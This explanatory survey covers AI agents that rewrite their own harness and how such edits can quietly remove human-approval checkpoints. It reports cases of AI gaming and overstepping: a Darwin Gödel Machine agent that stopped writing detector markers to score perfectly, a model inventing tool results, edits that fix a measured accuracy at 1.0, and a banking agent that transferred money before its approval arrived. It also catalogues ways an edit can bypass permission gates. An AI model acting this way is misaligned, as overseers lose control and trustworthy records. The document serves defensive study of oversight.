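# Preserving Human-Approval Checkpoints When AI Agents Rewrite Their Own Harness

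## Agent harnesses, approval checkpoints and self-editing

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. On its own, the model only writes text. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment), returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The harness also determines which actions need a person's approval, sends that person the request, and records what happened. Since 2023, researchers have been building agents that rewrite parts of their harness to perform better, and those parts can include the code that handles approval.

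In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase in their title to February 2026 and define the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that many papers use "scaffold" for much the same thing. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding, and found the same seven subsystems in all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. The most informative differences are in safety and permissions. In mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, this subsystem consists of a cost limit and a step limit. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it comprises policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and an operating-system sandbox,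 which restricts what a command can reach. An agent can evidently work without asking anyone for permission, so builders have to add any approval step themselves.

### One tool call, from request to record

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks the company's coding agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first issues a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, to run the tests, and gets back three failures. It issues more calls to read two files, then to edit one of them and rerun the tests, and finally replies in plain text that they pass. If the user had also wanted the fix to go live, the model's next reply would contain a tool call with the command that deploys the new version.

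When the model replies with a proposed action, the action has not yet run. Joshi (2026) built a desktop harness and, in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, catalogued 30 of the design decisions inside such a program. The paper calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The decision is made in the permission gate, the code that runs the action, refuses it, or holds it for a person.

In Claude Code, the gate checks each call in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its developer documentation:

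1. Hooks, small programs that a developer has attached, run first, and any of them can deny the call.
2. Deny rules come next. They apply even if a hook has said yes, and even in the mode that bypasses most permission questions.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to a callback, a function through which the application puts the question to its user.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve entire classes of action.
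5. Allow rules approve particular tools or commands.
6. The callback receives whatever the earlier steps have left open.

If the developer has written an ask rule for deployments, the command stops at the third step. Without that rule, a permissive mode or a broad allow rule could let it through, and the user would never hear of it. The documentation warns developers who put their checks in the callback that calls approved earlier skip it, so that those checks "are silently bypassed". The order of the steps is thus part of the policy, and someone who swaps two of them changes what reaches a person without touching a single rule. Other harnesses place a hard stop at the front: *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes hooks that block a call before it runs, whatever the prompt or the approval settings contain. <!-- -->

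The user now sees a confirmation prompt, a message that shows the proposed action and asks the user to approve or refuse it. (In this literature, "prompt" alone usually means text for the model.) Joshi wants the harness's own warning to appear above the agent's description, because the model writes that description and can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the user approves, the harness runs the deployment.

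Joshi's harness logs a call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs the result before showing it to anyone. If a crash happens in between, the log still has a record of the call, though its outcome is unknown. A harness that logged only at the end would have no record of it. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

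A checkpoint is any point where the harness must get or record a human decision. The three kinds are the permission gate, the confirmation prompt and the log. (The word also has two unrelated meanings. Claude Code uses it for a snapshot for undoing file changes, and machine-learning researchers use it for a saved set of model weights.) A protected effect is a change in the world that needs a human decision, such as a payment, a deletion or a deployment. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state or run of the system, before and after every edit, such as "no deployment runs without a recorded yes". A regression test is a test that developers rerun after each edit to check that something still works.

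Checkpoints can be faulty before any agent edits them. When Joshi checked his own harness against his 30-item checklist, 11 items held, 14 failed, and he left 5 untested. One of the failed items was the rule that refusals come before the mode, the hooks and any automatic approval. No second rater checked Joshi's assessment of his own work, though he had little reason to be harsh.

Fewer approval requests now go to people. Claude Code starts interactive sessions in an automatic mode, in which a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Similarly, Codex has Auto-review, in which a separate agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent is optimized to complete the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". A classifier's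 approval may well be sensible, but it isn't a human decision. If a person must still approve an action, someone has to record that requirement where the rest of the system enforces it.

### The self-editing loop

An agent improves its harness by trial and selection. A model called the editor, which may be the same model that the harness runs or a different one, reads the current harness and the records of earlier runs. It then writes a harness edit, which is a set of changes that the system applies together. The system builds the resulting variant and runs it on a batch of tasks, and an evaluator scores the results, usually with automatic pass/fail tests. The system then uses a selection rule to choose which version to keep, and that version becomes the parent of the next edit.

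Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, state their selection rule exactly. A fixed model works under harness *h*ₜ on two sets of tasks. The system groups the failed runs by cause and shows the groups to the same model, which proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. For each edit the system measures two changes in pass rate: Δ_in, on the "held-in" tasks whose run records the editor has seen, and Δ_ho, on "held-out" tasks whose records it has not. It accepts the edit if

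Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

The system accepts an edit only if neither pass rate falls and at least one rises. It merges all accepted edits into *h*ₜ₊₁. If no edit qualifies, *h*ₜ₊₁ is the same as *h*ₜ, and the next round starts from there.

The paper calls this regression testing, but it only tests for regressions in task performance. Both quantities in the rule are task pass rates, so the rule doesn't check whether a person approved an action, even though the paper's definition of a harness includes "permission policies". An edit that removed a confirmation prompt would pass or fail on its task scores alone, unless someone had written a task that depends on the prompt.

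### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to the systems of 2026

Ren and his co-authors trace the ambition to build self-improving AI back to I. J. Good, who speculated in 1966 about machines that design better machines, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-referential learning programs of 1987. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive lines by hand. Later systems used a benchmark instead of human judgement to select what to keep.

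The language-model line begins with *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It starts from a seed "improver", a program that takes another program and a measure of that program's usefulness, queries a language model, and returns a better version. Since the improver is itself a program, it can take itself as input:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*),

where *L* is the language model and *û* measures how much an improver helps on downstream tasks. The paper's bet was that an improver which is good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself.

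*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor, and keeps an archive of descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive. An agent is more likely to be picked if it scores well and less likely if it already has many working children, but every agent keeps some chance because a mediocre version may lead to a better one. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature that it lacks, and implements it in its own code. The resulting child is tested on a small set of tasks first and, if it does well, on larger ones.

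The DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, with the underlying models frozen. On Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two control versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so later improvements never made the editing better. The other had no archive and always built on the latest version. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts, and a form of peer review. To enter the archive, a child agent had to compile and still be able to edit code. These conditions help preserve the ability to self-improve, but an agent that had lost its permission gate would still meet both.

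The DGM could not edit the process around it: the archive, the choice of parents, and the fixed step that tells an agent what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits in a single editable program, so the improvement procedure can also be improved. The system developed persistent memory and performance tracking, which helped when the researchers transferred them to a different field, grading mathematics solutions. The choice of parents and the evaluation stayed fixed in the main experiments, but in a preliminary one the system could also change the choice of parents.

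People allow this because it works. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness that had a single shell tool and let the loop run unattended for ten rounds, about 32 hours. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's hand-built Codex harness. One model, GPT-5.4, did the tasks, analysed the failures and wrote the edits, so the gain cannot be explained by a stronger model writing the edits. The gain still deserves some caution because it comes from one campaign, was measured on the same tasks that steered the edits, and amounts to six or seven extra tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved barely more tasks than the original (75.6% against 75.2%), though it used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the pass rates of three other model families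 by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points.

Self-Harness tested three models on three benchmarks, and pass rates rose in all nine combinations. On held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9%. The editor never sees the runs on held-out tasks, but their scores help decide which edits are kept, so they are not an independent test. Still, gains in all nine combinations are hard to attribute to luck. The field has also grown quickly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites at least eight other systems of this kind from 2026, including one for robots and one for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

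### Text, configuration and source code

Whether a harness edit changes text or source code matters for approval checkpoints. Text edits alter prompts, stored memories and skills (written instructions for a particular kind of job), and they take effect only if the model reads the new text and follows it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, argue that such edits can change the agent's reasoning but not the decisions coded into the harness, and that their influence fades as instructions accumulate over weeks of use. Source code edits take effect on every run, regardless of the model, and can change any part of the harness, including the approval checkpoint.

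This distinction is not absolute, because a text edit can change which tool the model calls or how it describes an action to the person who must approve it. Where a second model does the approving, as in Codex's Auto-review, the policy it reads may itself be text.

Configuration lies between the two. A settings file can list commands that run without approval, and adding one line changes what the gate does without changing its code. Joshi's rule is that saved permissions belong in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. This layer is becoming more important. Barbaste and his co-authors compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found behavioural policy moving from prompts into configuration.

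Agentic Harness Engineering let its editor change all three layers, then measured where the gain came from by transplanting one component at a time into the original harness. Memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. Middleware is code that runs between the model's request and the tool, where a permission gate runs, so an editor trying to raise its score has good reason to change that layer. Lin and his co-authors blocked the editor from writing to the verifier, the tracer that records the runs, and the model settings, because an unconstrained editor might raise its score by disabling the verifier or swapping the model.

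MOSS edits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent platform in everyday use. An external coding agent writes the change, and the system tests the new version by replaying conversations that had gone badly. It replaces the running version only after the user consents, and rolls back automatically if the new version fails a health check. In one cycle, the mean score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. Four tasks are too few to establish much about quality, but the design shows that consent to a harness edit can be an ordinary step in the loop.

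### Why frozen weights do not fix behaviour

In nearly all of these systems, the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never change. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that the agent can still change. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do work they couldn't do before.

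Their formal argument assumes that a quality score starts at *V*₀ and never exceeds a bound *B*. The gains ηₜ across all rounds *t* cannot add up to more than *B* − *V*₀, so they must shrink toward zero as long as the bound stays fixed. However, an agent that can rewrite its tools and tests may become able to make changes that were previously out of reach, even if its weights stay the same. Frozen weights would then guarantee an eventual ceiling without determining the behaviour before it is reached. An audit that checks only whether the model has been retrained would miss these changes, and the authors note that current safety frameworks schedule their reassessments around training.

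Their argument assumes that rewriting the scaffold enlarges what an agent can reach, which they present as a hypothesis. They propose to test it by holding the model fixed and adding capabilities one at a time, but they do not run the experiment. The DGM's climb from 20% to 50% on a frozen model fits the hypothesis, although nobody in that study measured the set of reachable changes.

The case for approvals is much simpler and needs no hypothesis. The same model could produce the deployment request from the session above, word for word, under two harnesses. In one, an ask rule holds the command until the user answers. In the other, an edit has moved deployments onto the allow list, so the new version goes live before anyone has looked at it or had a say.

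*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate open problems: evolving harnesses without regression, and human oversight of safety-critical actions. They become the same problem once an agent edits the code that requests approval. The tools, memory, prompts and control flow may all change from one round to the next, and people have reason to want those changes. The question is what must stay true of the checkpoints as this happens.

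## How harness edits weaken checkpoints and how often reviewers notice

A harness edit can remove an approval checkpoint even when nobody asked for its removal. The editor is usually told to make the agent faster, simpler or better at its tasks, and waiting for a person's approval takes time and seldom raises a score. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which presents a system that edits its own harness, lists the removal of safety restrictions written into the harness as one of two risks. An edit can weaken a checkpoint by deleting it, adding a code path that bypasses it, changing what it means while making it more efficient, or altering the record it depends on.

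### Four ways to lose a checkpoint

The plainest way an edit can weaken a checkpoint is by deleting it. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models refine small programs over ten rounds in response to ordinary requests. When asked to "simplify the code", a model removed the function that validated user input before it reached a database. The remaining code still built its database queries in a safe form, so two static analysers (tools that search source code for known patterns of vulnerability) reported nothing new. The equivalent in a harness might be a tidy-up that merges two functions for sending email and keeps the shorter one, when only the longer one asked for the user's approval.

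Deleting the code around a check can do the same damage. Asked to "optimize performance", a model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded any error. Suppose a harness requests approval from a service that is down. The original error handling would stop the action, but with the empty block the program continues to the next line, and if that line starts the deployment, the deployment runs without approval.

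Some edits leave the check intact but add a code path that bypasses it. In Chen and colleagues' third case, someone asked for "an administrator shortcut" and the model wrote a route that skipped the permission check. Static analysis missed this one too. Suppose a calendar agent must get approval before it sends an invitation. The editor sees that the agent wastes many steps on large meetings, so it adds a tool that sends twenty invitations at once through the mail service, without requiring approval. The old tool still requires approval and still passes its test, and no line of the diff (the list of lines that an edit adds and removes) touches the permission gate.

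Optimizations are harder to spot because the check still runs and still gets an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, give the example of an agent that stores a permission decision to save time and keeps acting on it after the permission has lapsed. An edit might also reduce interruptions by changing a harness that asks before deleting each file into one that asks once about the whole folder. The user still sees a confirmation prompt and the log still records a yes, but nobody has decided whether to delete the one important file in the folder.

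Finally, some checks rely on a record. Suppose a harness allows a deployment if the log contains an approval for it. An edit that writes the log entry when the prompt appears, instead of when the user answers, would save a step and put an approval in the log before anyone had given one. (Whether an outsider can trust the log in the first place is a separate problem.)

Any of these edits can weaken a checkpoint without lowering a task score, and several small edits can together have the same effect. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of probes before adopting an edit. If the new version performs its tasks as well but has wider authority over tools, or no longer asks for a required confirmation, the survey advises narrowing the edit, quarantining it or sending it for review.

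### The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM provides a real example of an altered record. Its developers had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they used, sometimes invented tool use when its context grew very long. It would write, as plain text, a command to run tests and a result showing that they had all passed, though no test had run. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to fix this.

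The researchers detected invented tool calls by having the harness write markers whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three software tasks and earned up to one point per task for avoiding invented calls. It could reach two points if it also really used its tools throughout. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

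Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Node 96 in the archive scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting tool use from the model's text when no tool had run. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying problem remained.

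The edit looks like routine cleanup. It replaces three marked entries with one structured record of the tool's name, input and result, under the code comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know about the detector would probably have approved it, since the new log holds everything a human reader would want. An approval system has the same weakness if a monitor counts human answers by looking for a particular kind of log entry. Hiding the detection code helped somewhat, since the researchers saw this sort of gaming more often when they left it visible. The diff doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but anyone relying on the detector would be misled either way.

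### Where an edit breaks the harness, and what it breaks

One case is little evidence of how often such edits occur. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to measure their frequency and how well a reviewer can find them. Their introductory example is a large, mostly harmless edit in which two lines overwrite the agent's measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it.

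Harness tampering has been defined as an edit that breaks an integrity condition, such as authorization or faithful recording, in a way an auditor can see by comparing the code before and after the edit. The definition doesn't depend on intent or on whether the edit raised the score.

The paper gives each case two labels. The first identifies which of five roles the affected code plays. Execution code configures and runs a version of the agent. Evaluation code scores its outputs, and selection code uses those scores to keep or reject versions. Recording code saves versions, results and decisions, and propagation code passes versions, memory and records on to later rounds. The second label identifies which of seven obligations the edit violated.

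| Obligation | What must hold | Illustration for approvals (not from the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The "human approval rate" includes calls that a rule approved |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or decision it stands for | The log shows "approved" for a request that timed out |
| Procedural integrity | A decision follows the procedure that governs it | Automatic approval runs ahead of the deny rules |
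| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and the resources they reach stay within permitted limits | A new batch tool sends invitations without passing the gate |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its identity, contents and validity | An edit rewrites the file of saved permissions |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries its true source, run and version | The log credits the user with a classifier's answer |
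| Required-set completeness | Every required member is present at the moment of decision | A payment that needs two approvals runs after one |

The DGM's logging edit would presumably count as a recording case that violates protected artifact integrity, because the instructions had put the markers off limits, but someone else might classify it as a violation of representational fidelity. The boundaries between the obligations are not sharp, and the paper's results suggest that auditors find the labels hard to apply.

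### Testing auditors with planted edits

Real harness edits come with no verified labels, so nobody can score an auditor on them directly. Wang and colleagues therefore used a model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to plant tampering in recorded edits from the DGM, its successor HyperAgents, and AFlow, which searches for better agent workflows. Sol inserted between one and five pairs of small modifications into each edit. In each pair, one modification violated a stated obligation, while the other sat at the same place and served the same apparent purpose without violating anything. An auditor that had only learned to recognize Sol's style would flag both modifications and gain nothing.

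The auditors took two tests. In classification (1,765 samples), the auditor received the whole diff, the original files and the line numbers of one modification, and had to decide whether that modification was tampering. In localization (1,801 samples), the auditor had to find the tampering without line numbers. Recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless twins that the auditor flagged.

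| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localization recall | False-positive rate | Cost of the localization run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
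| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Claude Opus 5 was the best at judging lines that someone had already pointed out, and GPT 5.6 Sol found the most tampering unaided. Sol may have had an advantage because it had also written the planted modifications, although Opus 5 came within three points of it. Training mainly taught the small Qwen model to flag modifications whether or not they were harmful. It caught 83% of the tampering but also flagged 81% of the harmless twins. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 56.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so vocabulary alone is only a weak sign of tampering.

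Even good auditors often failed to identify what was wrong. On the classification task, Opus 5 identified the right functional role for 47.6% of the tampered samples and the right obligation for 49.5%, with missed cases counted as wrong. A person who receives its flag would often have to work out for themselves which condition the edit broke.

### What a flag is worth

To audit real runs, the researchers chose GPT 5.6 Luna, which cost about 3% as much as Sol in the localization test. Its recall was 74.9% and its false-positive rate was 6.3%. The test had equal numbers of tampered and harmless edits, so about 92% of Luna's flags on them would be correct. Tampered edits are presumably much rarer in practice, so a smaller share of flags would be correct there.

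Suppose that Luna reads 100 separate modifications and that 5 of them are bad.

- It flags 5 × 0.749 ≈ 3.7 of the bad ones and misses about 1.3.
- It flags 95 × 0.063 ≈ 6.0 of the good ones.
- Of about 9.7 flags in total, 3.7 are correct, or roughly 38%.

A person who checks every flag has to read about ten modifications instead of a hundred, but most of the ten will be harmless and one bad modification will probably go unflagged. Switching to Sol would catch 4.3 of the five bad modifications instead of 3.7, but would raise false alarms from 6.0 to 8.8, so only a third of its flags would be correct.

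Both of Luna's rates are for single planted modifications in the localization test, averaged over the recorded edits that contained them, not for whole iterations. In one iteration, a self-improving agent applies a whole harness edit, which may contain many modifications, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If an edit held 10 harmless modifications and Luna flagged each independently with a probability of 6.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. With 20 modifications, it would be 73%. Ordinary code probably triggers fewer false alarms than the planted twins, which are placed exactly where tampering could occur and do a similar job. How many fewer is unknown because the test counted false positives only on the twins.

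### Findings in real runs

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna on the published records of five systems, auditing each iteration once. The systems were the DGM, HyperAgents, AFlow, ADAS and ScientistOne. In ADAS, a fixed model keeps writing new agent designs. ScientistOne is an automated research system that does not evolve its own harness, but its agents do edit their workspaces and shared configuration.

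| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown (records too incomplete to trace ancestry) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column counts the findings that each final agent's lineage had picked up. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100. Selection on task scores would not be expected to remove them. Several of AFlow's final agents, from runs of 20 iterations or fewer, had no findings in their ancestry.

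Luna, a model with known error rates, produced these percentages, and the researchers checked only a sample of its output by hand, so they should not be read as measured rates of tampering. By the arithmetic above, false alarms alone could produce a rate like that of HyperAgents if its edits were large and Luna flagged ordinary code as often as it flagged the twins. Systems that make bigger edits would also look worse than systems that make small ones, even if both were equally clean. However, Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which could make the percentages too low. The persistence results have a similar weakness, because a harmless line that Luna wrongly flagged in round 5 is as likely to survive to round 80 as real tampering.

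The DGM's developers had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it generated. Both accounts can be true, because an edit can drop part of a record without malice, and a researcher looking for sabotage could reasonably overlook it.

Most of these findings probably have little to do with human approval. In HyperAgents, which accounts for 425 of the 774 findings, 59% concerned code that evaluates agents. In the DGM, the largest share, 30%, concerned recording, and in ADAS 42% concerned execution. When the findings are grouped by obligation, the most common category was procedural integrity in HyperAgents and ADAS, provenance in AFlow, and representational fidelity in the DGM. Authorization, the category closest to a permission gate, was not the most common in any of the four. The DGM evaluates its modifications without human intervention, so it had no human sign-off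 on edits to lose. The audit is decent evidence that self-improving systems accept and keep edits that damage their own scoring and records, but it doesn't measure how often edits damage approvals.

### Model panels and human reviewers

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has talked with the public and rewritten its own code since February 2026. Several models review each proposed change, and the system does not record a clean pass if too few of them respond. By early August the agent had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the recent block rate was 63.5%. The deployment has no independent list of which edits were bad, so the number of bad edits that got through is unknown. The developers warn that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

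Newer models review code better when given more time. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on reviewing patches to Django, a web framework. Some of the patches looked plausible but were wrong. All three models accepted fewer of the wrong patches at a high effort setting than at a low one. For Opus 5.5, a medium setting did as well as the high one and cost less. The wrong patches contained ordinary programming errors, so the result may not carry over to edits that weaken approval checks.

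The evidence on human reviewers is older and not very encouraging. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them working developers, a code change with a missing input check. For 80 of them, the missing check allowed a textbook attack on a database, and 52 noticed it. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a negative value would benefit the user. Only 14 noticed. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Another 13 found the database flaw and 7 found the range flaw, but 60 people never found theirs.

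The less obvious flaw is the better comparison for a lost checkpoint, because in both cases the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A deleted check should be easier to notice than a new path around the gate, because only the deletion shows up as removed lines in the diff.

Reviewers notice far more security flaws when they are told to look for them. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed code with two planted security flaws. Among the 33 who had no special instructions, one noticed that the program wrote passwords into an error log, and seven noticed an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Among those told to look for security problems, about 46% found the first flaw and 62% found the second, so roughly half still missed the leaked passwords. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference.

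Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. From the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habit the more likely explanation because people who approved more also commented less.

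Reviewers look more closely at changes they recognize as sensitive. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security-related submissions drew more than twice as many review comments as their other work, and reviewers accepted them less often. However, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses in the security patches they accepted, while rejecting other patches over minor issues. A harness edit that removes someone's approval may never get this closer review. In the experiments of Chen and his co-authors, the harmful edits came from requests to simplify the code, speed it up and add a shortcut, and two of the three sound like routine maintenance.

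## Stating a checkpoint as an invariant

Reviewers miss a lost approval because they would have to notice something that is no longer there. Software can check for the approval on every run if someone has first written down what "ask a person first" requires. The phrase leaves open whether an agent whose manager approved a payment this morning may make it tonight, make it twice, or make a slightly larger one.

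An agent in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, made a larger one. It needed a manager's approval before it released money from a reserve, and it had one for $43,650. It then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. In the benchmark's simulated time, the run went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:25:15 | Manager approves $43,650 |
| 09:35:57 | Agent submits a new request for $51,800 |
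| 09:37:34 | Agent reads the new request, which is still pending |
| 09:38:59 | Agent transfers $51,800 |
| 09:42:10 | Manager approves $51,800 |

By 09:43 the records showed an approval and a transfer, both for $51,800, so an end-of-day check comparing them would have found nothing wrong. The benchmark gave the run no credit because the approval came three minutes after the transfer. In another attempt, the same model got the larger sum approved first and received full marks.

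### A run as a sequence of events

A checkable rule therefore has to describe the order of events. Write a run as a sequence e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, which computer scientists call a trace. Let *x* stand for one exact effect, including its operation, target and contents, and let *a* be the serial number of an approval. Seven kinds of event are enough:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| req(*x*) | The harness asks a person to approve *x* |
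| app(*a*, *x*, *d*) | The person approves *x*; approval *a* expires at time *d* |
| rev(*a*) | The person withdraws approval *a* |
| log(*a*, *x*) | The harness records the decision |
| pass(*x*, *a*) | The permission gate lets *x* run, citing *a* |
| eff(*x*, *a*) | The protected effect *x* happens under *a* |
| edit(*v*, *b*) | The gate, its rules or its logging code changes to version *v* under approval *b* |

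The effect events should come from the system that carries out the effect, such as the bank's server, because if an agent's new code bypasses the gate, the agent's own harness may have no record of the payment.

*VIGIL* (2026) applies the same idea to agent skills. Its monitor keeps a trace of typed events and uses a logic solver to check rules such as "this action may run only after that guard".

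### Six invariants

The six invariants below combine conditions from several sources. The first five apply at every position *j* where eⱼ = eff(*x*, *a*). The time of that event is tⱼ.

| Invariant | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Every protected effect passes the gate | ∃ *i* < *j*: eᵢ = pass(*x*, *a*) |
| Binding | The approval names the exact effect | ∃ *i* < *j*: eᵢ = app(*a*, *x*, *d*) |
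| Freshness | The approval has not expired, and nobody has revoked it | tⱼ ≤ *d*, and no *i* < *j* has eᵢ = rev(*a*) |
| Single use | One approval covers one effect | no *i* ≠ *j* has eᵢ = eff(*y*, *a*), for any *y* |
| Recording | The log holds the decision before the effect happens | ∃ *h* < *i* < *j*: e_h = app(*a*, *x*, *d*) and eᵢ = log(*a*, *x*) |
| Guarded change | The gate and its rules change only with approval from outside the agent | for every eⱼ = edit(*v*, *b*), ∃ *i* < *j*: eᵢ = app(*b*, *v*, *d*), from a person the agent does not control |

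Mediation, the oldest of these, comes from the computer security literature of the 1970s. Zhang and Zhang (2026) make it a premise of their main theorem in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*. In practice, listing the protected effects is the hard part. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, warned that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching the approval to a capability, such as transmitting information to outsiders, instead of to a tool's name, so that a calendar invitation to an external guest needs the same approval as an email. That would also cover a new tool that sends invitations in bulk, as long as someone has labelled the tool correctly.

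Binding and freshness fail in real products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the effect the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval was still accepted after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten after the user approved it. A harness can handle the rewritten script by including a fingerprint of its contents in *x*, so that a changed script counts as a different effect. Facts outside the request, such as the current version of a support ticket, need a separate check, which Santos-Grueiro adds to the conditions for a valid approval.

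The freshness condition must hold when the effect happens, not just when the gate checks it. Suppose the gate lets a deployment through, the user withdraws the approval, and the deployment then goes live. The trace contains pass(*x*, *a*), rev(*a*) and eff(*x*, *a*) in that order, so the effect violates freshness even though the approval was valid when the gate checked it. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to make the final check and the effect a single indivisible step.

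Zhang and Zhang call a grant fresh if nobody has revoked or suspended it and the agent has used it fewer than τ times, so setting τ = 1 makes it single-use. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that turns each approval into a right to one execution. The system claims that right just before the first effect, so it is already used when a retry or a second worker tries to claim it. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill prove binding and single use for an approval protocol.

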